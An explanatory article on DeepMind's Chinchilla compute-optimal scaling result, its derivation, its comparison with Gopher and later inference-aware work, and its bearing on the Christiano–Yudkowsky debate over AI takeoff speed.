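# Chinchilla compute-optimal scaling and what it showed about AI takeoff

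## The takeoff dispute and the quantities in a scaling law

Chinchilla is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in March 2022. DeepMind built it to test the claim that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The test supported the claim, as Chinchilla was much smaller than the leading models, was trained on far more text, and outperformed a larger model trained with about the same amount of computation.

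The Chinchilla result changed how laboratories train their models. It also became part of an older argument about "takeoff", which AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, describes as AI's transition from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. People who expect a gradual transition and people who expect an abrupt one interpret the result in opposite ways. Judging between these interpretations requires a few quantities and a fair statement of what each side had committed to before the result came out.

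### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. During training, the model receives text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. D is the number of tokens in the training run.

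All of this costs arithmetic. Training compute, C, is the total number of operations, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, a rule of thumb gives:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. For each parameter, processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model with 2 billion parameters that trains on 10 billion tokens needs the same amount. The budget fixes the product of N and D but not the split between them, and Chinchilla was about how to choose that split.

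Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it was one half, the loss is about 0.69. The average loss would be zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and no model does this on ordinary text because people do not write predictably enough.

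A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from N, D or C. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. In the simplest kind, loss falls as a power of compute, L = a × C⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train some small models, draw the line, and predict roughly what loss a model would reach with a thousand times more compute.

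A scaling law fitted to small models depends on how those models were trained as well as on how much compute they used. If developers divided each compute budget badly between model size and training text, the law may fit their results very well and still underestimate the performance possible with the same compute. In 2021, developers commonly followed OpenAI's 2020 advice to put most extra compute into more parameters.

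### The two accounts at the end of 2021

The argument over takeoff goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades. Yudkowsky thought the critical period might last from hours to a few years. Scott Alexander's summary of the later debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson.

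*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so somebody will build it first. The second is that the slightly worse version would itself transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military strength as the powerful AI. If both premises hold, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed.

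He also gave this prediction a form that could fail. World output, he wrote, will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By Alexander's figure world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year and a one-year doubling 100%. The test thus asks whether the world economy spends some years in an intermediate state, already growing faster than any modern economist has seen it grow, before it reaches the extreme one. (The four-year interval has to close before the one-year interval opens. Otherwise the test would be nearly impossible to fail, since four years that contain a one-year doubling will, barring a slump, show a doubling themselves.)

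Yudkowsky and Christiano argued the matter in a series of online chats in the autumn of 2021. In the first, on 14 and 15 September, Yudkowsky began by going through the 2018 essay passage by passage. He granted that powerful systems have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, he argued, have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but no spacecraft. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off on average. At 0.999 the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows without outside help, though the two piles might look almost identical.

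Yudkowsky took the other side on the output test, expecting world growth to stay near its ordinary rate until an AI crossed some threshold and ended the world, with no four-year doubling of output first. His reasons were partly about institutions. He argued that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it, so a better design tool adds little to output. The test is therefore a poor way to settle the technical question. Late in the same conversation, Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky's view of regulation removed most of the easily specified predictions on which they might have differed.

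The dispute rested on a disagreement about where progress comes from. In the November exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he is surprised by a giant jump when many people have been working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, and that many people will generally be working on any problem worth a lot of money. On his view, jumps happen in neglected fields, such as Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He had conceded in September that individual projects may leap ahead when somebody tells them about a trick they had missed, but he said that state-of-the-art projects have already found the easy improvements. That claim is about the leading laboratories, so a mistake in their own training recipe would count against it.

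Yudkowsky thought the history of technology was full of decisive prototypes that came from poorly funded parts of large fields. He thought somebody might spend a billion dollars on the path that led to general intelligence before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. After a dispute over whether a game-playing program, EfficientZero, had broken its trend, he described his central picture as one in which a "gear gets added and things start to happen". He contrasted this with a dial that somebody turns up by half each year. He thought a new gear that looked like a 20% improvement on paper could make another component work that had not worked at all before.

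Unsurprisingly, then, Christiano and Yudkowsky valued trend lines differently. In their conversation of 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, they discussed Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had extrapolated the growth of computing power in a 1988 book. Yudkowsky held that Moravec got the graph right but nearly everything he inferred from it wrong, because the inference also needed a curve for algorithms, which Moravec did not have. Christiano replied that the book seemed to put human-level AI about forty years out, which was not a bad forecast by anyone's standards, and that extrapolation had a much better record than other ways of predicting. Yet Yudkowsky would not bet against particular trends. He said that with two years of data on some benchmark, he would not necessarily predict a break either. He expected some trends to break upward but did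 not claim to know which.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to naming evidence that a scaling law could provide. Yudkowsky expected that models would lose GPT-3's air of not really understanding what was going on only after a large architectural innovation. Christiano thought that adding layers, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough, and that innovations along the way would help about as much as modest increases in compute. Cotra proposed that sharp upward breaks in the trend from model size to performance should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano agreed that any big break would be significant evidence. His example was an algorithmic change that improved loss as much as making the model ten times larger, on tasks of real economic value. He then qualified this, saying that a given task might well see one innovation of that size even if such innovations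 didn't account for most of its progress, so the evidence depends partly on how often they happen.

Yudkowsky made no matching commitment. In the September 14–15 chat, Christiano had asked him whether curves of loss against model size would look distinctive as models approached what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the transformer, which everyone regards as a major invention, had made those curves jump, and Christiano said not really. Yudkowsky added that the decisive technology might at first produce no big jump on existing tasks and instead do well on less popular ones. A smooth loss curve would therefore be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's account, while a break in the curve would count against Christiano's.

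Both accounts are less absolute than this description suggests. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

### Arrival date, speed and continuity

"Soon", "fast" and "sudden" are easy to confuse, and a good deal of the writing on takeoff does confuse them.

The arrival date is when AI of some stated power first exists. Someone can expect it in ten years or in eighty and still hold either view of what the approach will look like, but the date and the approach are not completely independent. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his own prediction would have failed if the world were transformed beyond recognition as early as 2025, because it assumed an industry with trillions of dollars behind it, and there would have been no time to build one.

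Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from moderately to extremely capable, whenever that happens. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A later Open Philanthropy report measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on speed than their tone suggests. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky thought going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano believed it would take roughly a couple of years. Both agreed that a system able to improve itself explosively within two hours would come after one that needed two years to do it. They disagreed about whether the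 gap between those systems would be longer than two years.

Continuity concerns the shape of the path of AI progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reserves the word "discontinuous" for a step in the capability of AI or in its rate of change, and calls growth that accelerates without such a step "continuous, but fast". Christiano himself sketched a case of this, in which AI output doubles every year while humans do the research, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three, and so on. The growth has no step, but in theory the infinitely many doublings from the six-month one onward would take only twelve months in total.

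A jump can also occur without any takeoff. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero was some 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. After corrections, he put it at about ten years ahead of schedule. This large discontinuity had no noticeable effect on the world economy.

So Christiano's output test does not isolate continuity, and it can give the wrong answer about it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, as it did before, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output goes from 100 to 112 after one year and to 205 after two. The first one-year doubling begins about thirteen months in, and output has risen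 by only about a quarter over the four years before that. Under the test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though both parts of the economy grew at constant rates throughout.

Loss curves avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on regulatory approval or the size of the AI industry. Well-funded laboratories had relied on scaling laws to plan their largest models, so a correction that lowers the whole trend line without new hardware may be the kind of break that Christiano said would count against him. How strongly it counts depends on how much extra compute would have given the same improvement, and on whether the correction was a rare event or one of the routine improvements his account already allows.

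## Splitting a training budget between model size and data

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. Under this Kaplan rule, a laboratory with ten times as much compute should build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. After three tenfold increases in compute, the model would be about 150 times as large and would train on six or seven times as much text.

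The rule followed from the observation that larger models reach a given loss after training on less text than small models need. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "convergence is inefficient" and that a developer should train a very large model and stop early rather than train a small one until it stops improving. Most of the modest increase in text would go into larger batches (the tokens a model processes between adjustments of its parameters). The number of adjustments would rise by only about 7% for each tenfold increase in compute. The largest model behind these estimates had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, had more than a hundred times as many.

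Over the next two years, the leading models grew while the amount of text they trained on stayed much the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) all trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, and Google's LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and trained on 168 billion tokens. All five trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, attributed the pattern to the Kaplan rule and to developers copying GPT-3's training setup.

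### Three estimates of the best split

DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team then estimated the best split using three methods that share many runs but make different assumptions.

One method used whole training curves, which plot a model's loss as it falls with added compute. A small model improves quickly and then flattens, while a large one improves slowly at first, because each token takes more compute, and overtakes the small one later. When many curves are plotted together, their lower edge (the envelope) shows the lowest loss that any model reached for each amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recorded the best model's size and token count at 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to the results.

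This method has a trap in it. Developers shrink the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, over the course of a run according to a schedule. A model halfway through a long schedule is still making large adjustments, and its loss is worse than it would have been under a schedule planned for half the length. Readings taken midway through long runs therefore make short training look worse than it is. To limit the problem, the team trained every model size with four schedules, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. All the winning points then fell in the last 15% of a run, where the schedule had nearly finished. (Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, which the DeepMind team gave as one reason for the different answer.)

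A more direct method fixes the compute and varies only the split. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At 10²¹ FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 167 billion tokens and one with 10 billion parameters on about 17 billion. For each budget, the final losses form a valley when plotted against model size. Loss rises to the left of the bottom because the models are too small to make full use of their text, and to the right because they have too little text for their size. Fitting a parabola to each valley locates its bottom, and fitting a power law to the nine bottoms shows how the best model size grows with compute. The valleys are visible in the raw results, so this method needs no theory of how loss depends on size and data.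 However, the trend must be extrapolated a long way to reach Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which was almost 200 times larger than the largest of the nine.

The remaining method fits a formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The team fitted the five constants to the logarithms of the observed losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. The published fit is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes about 18% of the data term.

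### From the formula to the best split

The published fit turns the choice of N and D into a short calculation. The budget requires 6 × N × D = C, so D can be replaced by C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying by N gives a simple condition:

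α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side is how much the loss falls for a given percentage increase in parameters, and the right side is how much it falls for the same percentage increase in tokens. Each increase requires the same amount of compute. If the sides are unequal, a developer can lower the loss without using more compute by shifting some of it to whichever increase reduces the loss more.

For Gopher, the size term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or about 0.05, and the data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.25. Multiplying each term by its exponent gives 0.018 for size and 0.070 for data. Gopher was undertrained in the sense that 1% more tokens would have lowered its loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

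Solving the condition together with the budget gives the best size and data for any C:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The exponents swap places, so β, which belongs to the data term, is the numerator of the exponent for model size. This happens because a term with a smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so its input has to grow faster to keep the two sides in balance. In the published fit, β is slightly smaller than α, so the best number of tokens grows slightly faster than the best number of parameters.

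The three methods give these results, with the Kaplan rule for comparison:

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best N at Gopher's budget | Best D at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed-compute profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | about 2.4 trillion |
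| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion | about 0.2 trillion |

The exponents and the first three model sizes come from DeepMind. The token count for the fitted formula is the number of tokens the budget allows for a model with 40 billion parameters. The Kaplan row starts from 4.68 billion parameters, which is DeepMind's reading of what the Kaplan rule recommends at 10²¹ FLOP, and applies the exponent of 0.73 from there. By the Kaplan rule, even Gopher was small for its budget.

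At 10²¹ FLOP, the envelope method gives an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, and the Kaplan rule gives a model only about 1.6 times larger. This ratio grows by a factor of about 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching seven at Gopher's budget. A laboratory could have followed the Kaplan rule at modest scale for years and lost very little.

The popular summary of the Chinchilla result is "20 tokens per parameter". When both exponents are close to one half, parameters and tokens grow in step and their ratio stays the same at every budget. The envelope method puts the best training set at 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for one with 10 billion and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. With D = 20N, the budget equation becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For Gopher's budget:

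N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰

This gives 69 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, Gopher was too large for its budget. DeepMind would have needed about 17 times as much compute and some 6 to 7 trillion tokens for 280 billion parameters to be the right choice.

The fitted formula does not give the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, although people often quote the two together. With the printed constants, the solution above gives G ≈ 1.34, N ≈ 32 billion and D ≈ 3.0 trillion, or about 93 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's own estimate was 40 billion parameters, and rounding in the printed constants explains part of the difference. But even 40 billion parameters would mean 60 tokens per parameter, and the mismatch with the other two methods is one reason the research group Epoch AI re-estimated the constants in 2024.

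The mismatch hardly matters for the choice DeepMind faced. The published fit predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher, 1.937 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.931 for the split that minimizes predicted loss under the formula. Missing the best model size by a factor of two raises the predicted loss only slightly, but Gopher was much further from the best size than that.

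Hoffmann and colleagues also checked whether the split depended on the kind of text by repeating the fixed-compute method on C4, a public collection of web pages, and on code from GitHub. On C4, the exponent for model size was 0.50 and the best size at Gopher's budget was 73 billion parameters. On GitHub code, the exponent was 0.53 and the best size was 59 billion. These results agree closely, given how different code is from ordinary prose.

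### Chinchilla against Gopher

Earlier estimates from small models had misled the field, so DeepMind tested its new estimates at full scale. The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's training budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens.

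The models were alike in most other ways. Both are transformers with 80 layers, but Chinchilla's layers are half as wide. Both trained on MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code, although the team changed the proportions slightly for Chinchilla to supply 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's training still went through the Wikipedia portion more than three times. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17% more than Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³.

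DeepMind also improved some details between the two runs. Chinchilla used AdamW, a newer version of Gopher's optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, no longer standardised unusual characters, and the team found that this helped with mathematics and chemistry. About 94% of the tokens in its vocabulary matched Gopher's.

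On the Massive Multitask Language Understanding test (MMLU), a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On 62 varied and often odd language tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse on four of these, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Three or four of the eight subjects and tasks where Chinchilla did worse involve formal reasoning. This may be chance, because the subjects have few questions and both models scored poorly on them, but the loss formula does not guarantee that every skill improves when the average loss does.

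Chinchilla's margin over Gopher varied a good deal on other tests. On RACE-h, a reading test built from school exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, the scores were 80.8% and 79.2%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the two models scored the same. Chinchilla also beat the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests for which both had results.

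Hoffmann and colleagues compared how well Chinchilla and Gopher predict text from the Pile, a public collection drawn from many sources. They used bits per byte, which is the loss rescaled so that models with different tokenizers can be compared, and lower is better. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile they tested. It scored 0.337 against Gopher's 0.377 on GitHub code, and 0.548 against 0.656 on the Gutenberg books. They warned against relying on these numbers because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen the test passages, and some of its advantage might come from memorization. They gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered leakage less of a concern.

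The other weakness of the comparison is that Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and data. In a side experiment with models of 680 million parameters, the team found that Chinchilla's optimiser settings clearly beat Gopher's with everything else equal. Some of the 7.6 points on MMLU must therefore come from the optimiser, but nobody trained the additional large model that would show how much. DeepMind also trained each large model only once.

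Experiments with matched training setups also support the new split. In the fixed-compute runs, loss is lowest at an intermediate model size. The team also compared two models at 10²¹ FLOP with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the Kaplan rule's choice, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the team's own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla itself mainly shows that the trend continues for another two orders of magnitude in compute. Its gain on 51 of 57 subjects is large enough that some of it would remain after a fair allowance for the difference in optimiser.

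At least five well-funded laboratories had been training models on less than a tenth of the text per parameter that DeepMind now recommended. All of them could have made the same correction without a new architecture, which matters for the takeoff argument.

### Counting the cost of use

The 20-to-1 ratio minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute. This is the right goal for a developer who only wants to train a model and measure it. But a model with many users also uses compute after training, and the amount depends on the model's size.

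Producing or reading one token in use takes about 2 × N operations, against 6 × N in training, because the parameters no longer change. Chinchilla is therefore four times cheaper than Gopher for every token it handles, a benefit that Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out but left out of their optimisation. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put it in. They fixed the quality a developer wants, as a target loss, and looked for the model that reaches it at the lowest total cost:

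minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use, subject to L(N, D) = target loss

D_use is the number of tokens the model will handle over its whole life, counting both what users type and what the model writes. There is no general formula for the answer, and Sardana and colleagues found it numerically. The condition for the lowest cost is still easy to write down, using the same steps as before:

α × A/N^α = (1 + D_use/(3D)) × β × B/D^β

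If the model is never used after training, this reduces to the earlier condition. If it will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the bracket equals 2, and the left side should be twice the right. The developer should therefore stop enlarging the model at a point where adding parameters would still reduce the loss more than adding text.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A model with 7 billion parameters can match that quality if it trains for longer, and it needs 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOP for training and use combined, a reduction of 17%. The larger model therefore needs about 10²³ FLOP in total, with 2 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 5.2 × 10²² for use and the rest for training. For the smaller model, use falls to 2.8 × 10²²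 FLOP and training rises to roughly 5.5 × 10²², which is enough for about 1.3 trillion training tokens, or close to 190 per parameter.

The effect is small when use is light. If a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the total compute for training and use. The calculation assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training and has enough good text.

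It also assumes that the loss keeps falling when a small model trains on far more text than usual. DeepMind's runs mostly stayed below 100 tokens per parameter, and some researchers had suggested that a model could be too small ever to catch up with a compute-optimal one. Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratios tested, which were 10,000 for the smallest model and 1,000 for the others, and scores on ordinary tests also improved. But both improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict. Such formulas overestimate the value of additional text at extreme ratios, and therefore how far a developer should shrink the model. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a scaling law meant to account for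 use must be fitted to data that includes overtrained models.

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how far developers have taken the trade. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, this took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla. The published fit gives a loss of 1.95 for Llama and 1.94 for Chinchilla, but this comparison is rough because the models used different text and tokenizers. The fit also predicts too low a loss at such high ratios of tokens to parameters, so Llama's true figure is probably worse. In use, however, Llama needs only about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹ for Chinchilla, which offsets its extra training compute after about a trillion tokens.

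The way people use a model can shift the best split further toward data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers models that attempt each problem many times, so that one request uses as much compute as dozens of ordinary ones. When a single budget covers both training and these repeated attempts, it is again better to train a smaller model on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

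### Ratios in open models of 2025 and 2026

Many developers of open models publish parameter and token counts, so anyone can check the ratio between them. Epoch AI's table of these models, *training tokens per parameter*, lists 22 tokens per parameter for Meta's largest first-generation LLaMA model (65 billion parameters, February 2023), which is close to DeepMind's ratio. It lists 29 for Llama 2 70B (July 2023) and 214 for Llama 3 70B (April 2024).

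Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected parameter and training-token counts for 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The token counts include repeated passes over the same text, and the medians exclude models whose developers keep either count private.

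Many of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, those used for a given token, so C is roughly 6 × active parameters × D. Each model therefore has two ratios, tokens per total parameter and tokens per active parameter, which can differ by a factor of thirty.

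| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70B | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32B | 32B | 36T | 1,125 | 1,125 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27B | 27B | 14T | 519 | 519 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
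| OLMo 3 32B | 2025 | 32B | 32B | 6T | 188 | 188 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000B | 32B | 15.5T | 16 | 484 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744B | 40B | 28.5T | 38 | 713 | *GLM-5*; *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B | 13B | 32T | 113 | 2,460 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600B | 49B | 33T | 21 | 673 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 6.9B | 6.9B | 22T | 3,170 | 3,170 | *K2-Horizon* |
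| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32.2B | 32.2B | 22T | 683 | 683 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 | 36.2B | 4.7B | 22T | 608 | 4,720 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 376B | 23.6B | 15.1T | 40 | 640 | *K2-Horizon* |

The figures come from the developers' own reports where possible: DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) and, for GLM-5's parameters only, *GLM-5* (2026). The rest come from Epoch AI and the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), an online table of open models. B stands for billion and T for trillion. The parameter counts for K2-Horizon exclude the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back.

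The Chinchilla ratio is hard to apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because DeepMind derived it from dense models, in which total and active parameters are the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data roughly matches the ratio for its total parameters but is more than thirty times what the ratio calls for given its active parameters, and neither comparison is quite right. The K2 Team's results suggest that inactive parameters still contribute a good deal. Their 36B-A4B model came close to the performance of their dense 32B model after training on the same data, with one-seventh of the active parameters, though it also had a new attention design. Tokens per active parameter therefore exaggerate how far these models are from a compute-optimal split. Still, the trend towards more data per active parameter is too steep to be an artefact of the counting. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Open-weight models* estimates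 that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022.

Demand forecasts cannot explain all of the variation between models. Developers often train a whole family on the same text, which gives the smallest models the most tokens per parameter. Four of the six K2-Horizon models share the same 22 trillion tokens, and every Qwen3 model has 36 trillion. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a small Romanian project that did the same with 131 billion tokens. Its model with 160 million parameters has 791 tokens per parameter, and its largest, with 6 billion, has 22.

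Developers with limited hardware still have to decide how to split a fixed training budget between model size and data. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, which a South Korean team built in about four months with government funding. The team estimated how many FLOP it could use in that time, then balanced the size of the model against the number of training tokens.

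## Checking whether the fitted law can be trusted

OpenAI and DeepMind both fitted curves to many training runs, but at Gopher's compute budget their rules give optimal model sizes that differ by a factor of seven. Before relying on DeepMind's rule, a developer would want to know why OpenAI's was wrong and whether DeepMind made similar mistakes when estimating its constants. Other researchers have since investigated both questions.

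### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

DeepMind suspected that its best split between parameters and tokens differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI had used a single learning-rate schedule. That schedule was so long that the rate had hardly fallen by the time short runs ended. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule of the wrong length raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split. Two papers from June 2024 tested the idea and found that schedules explain little of the disagreement. Most of it came from the way OpenAI counted parameters and compute in very small models, and from training settings poorly suited to those models.

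In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The experiments were roughly the scale of OpenAI's originals. They copied the main features of OpenAI's setup, corrected them in stages, and estimated at each stage how fast the best model size grows with compute.

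| Setup | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The copied setup gives a higher exponent than the Kaplan rule's 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI got a raw estimate of 0.88, then lowered it with a calculated correction for their batch size.

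The largest correction concerns the model's last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out when it counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters in large models. It lowers the parameter count by only 8% in the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but in their smallest it lowers the count from 5.17 million to 0.33 million.

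Warmup is the opening stretch of a training run, when the learning rate climbs to its full value. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its run would end long before the warmup did. Small models therefore did best with far more text than they should have needed, because they had to get through the warmup. Larger budgets did not have this problem, so as compute increased, the best model size seemed to grow fast and the best amount of text slowly.

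The batch size caused similar trouble. A model trained on 100 million tokens in batches of half a million updates its parameters only about 190 times. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting to the size of the model, which gave their smallest model batches of about 41,000 tokens.

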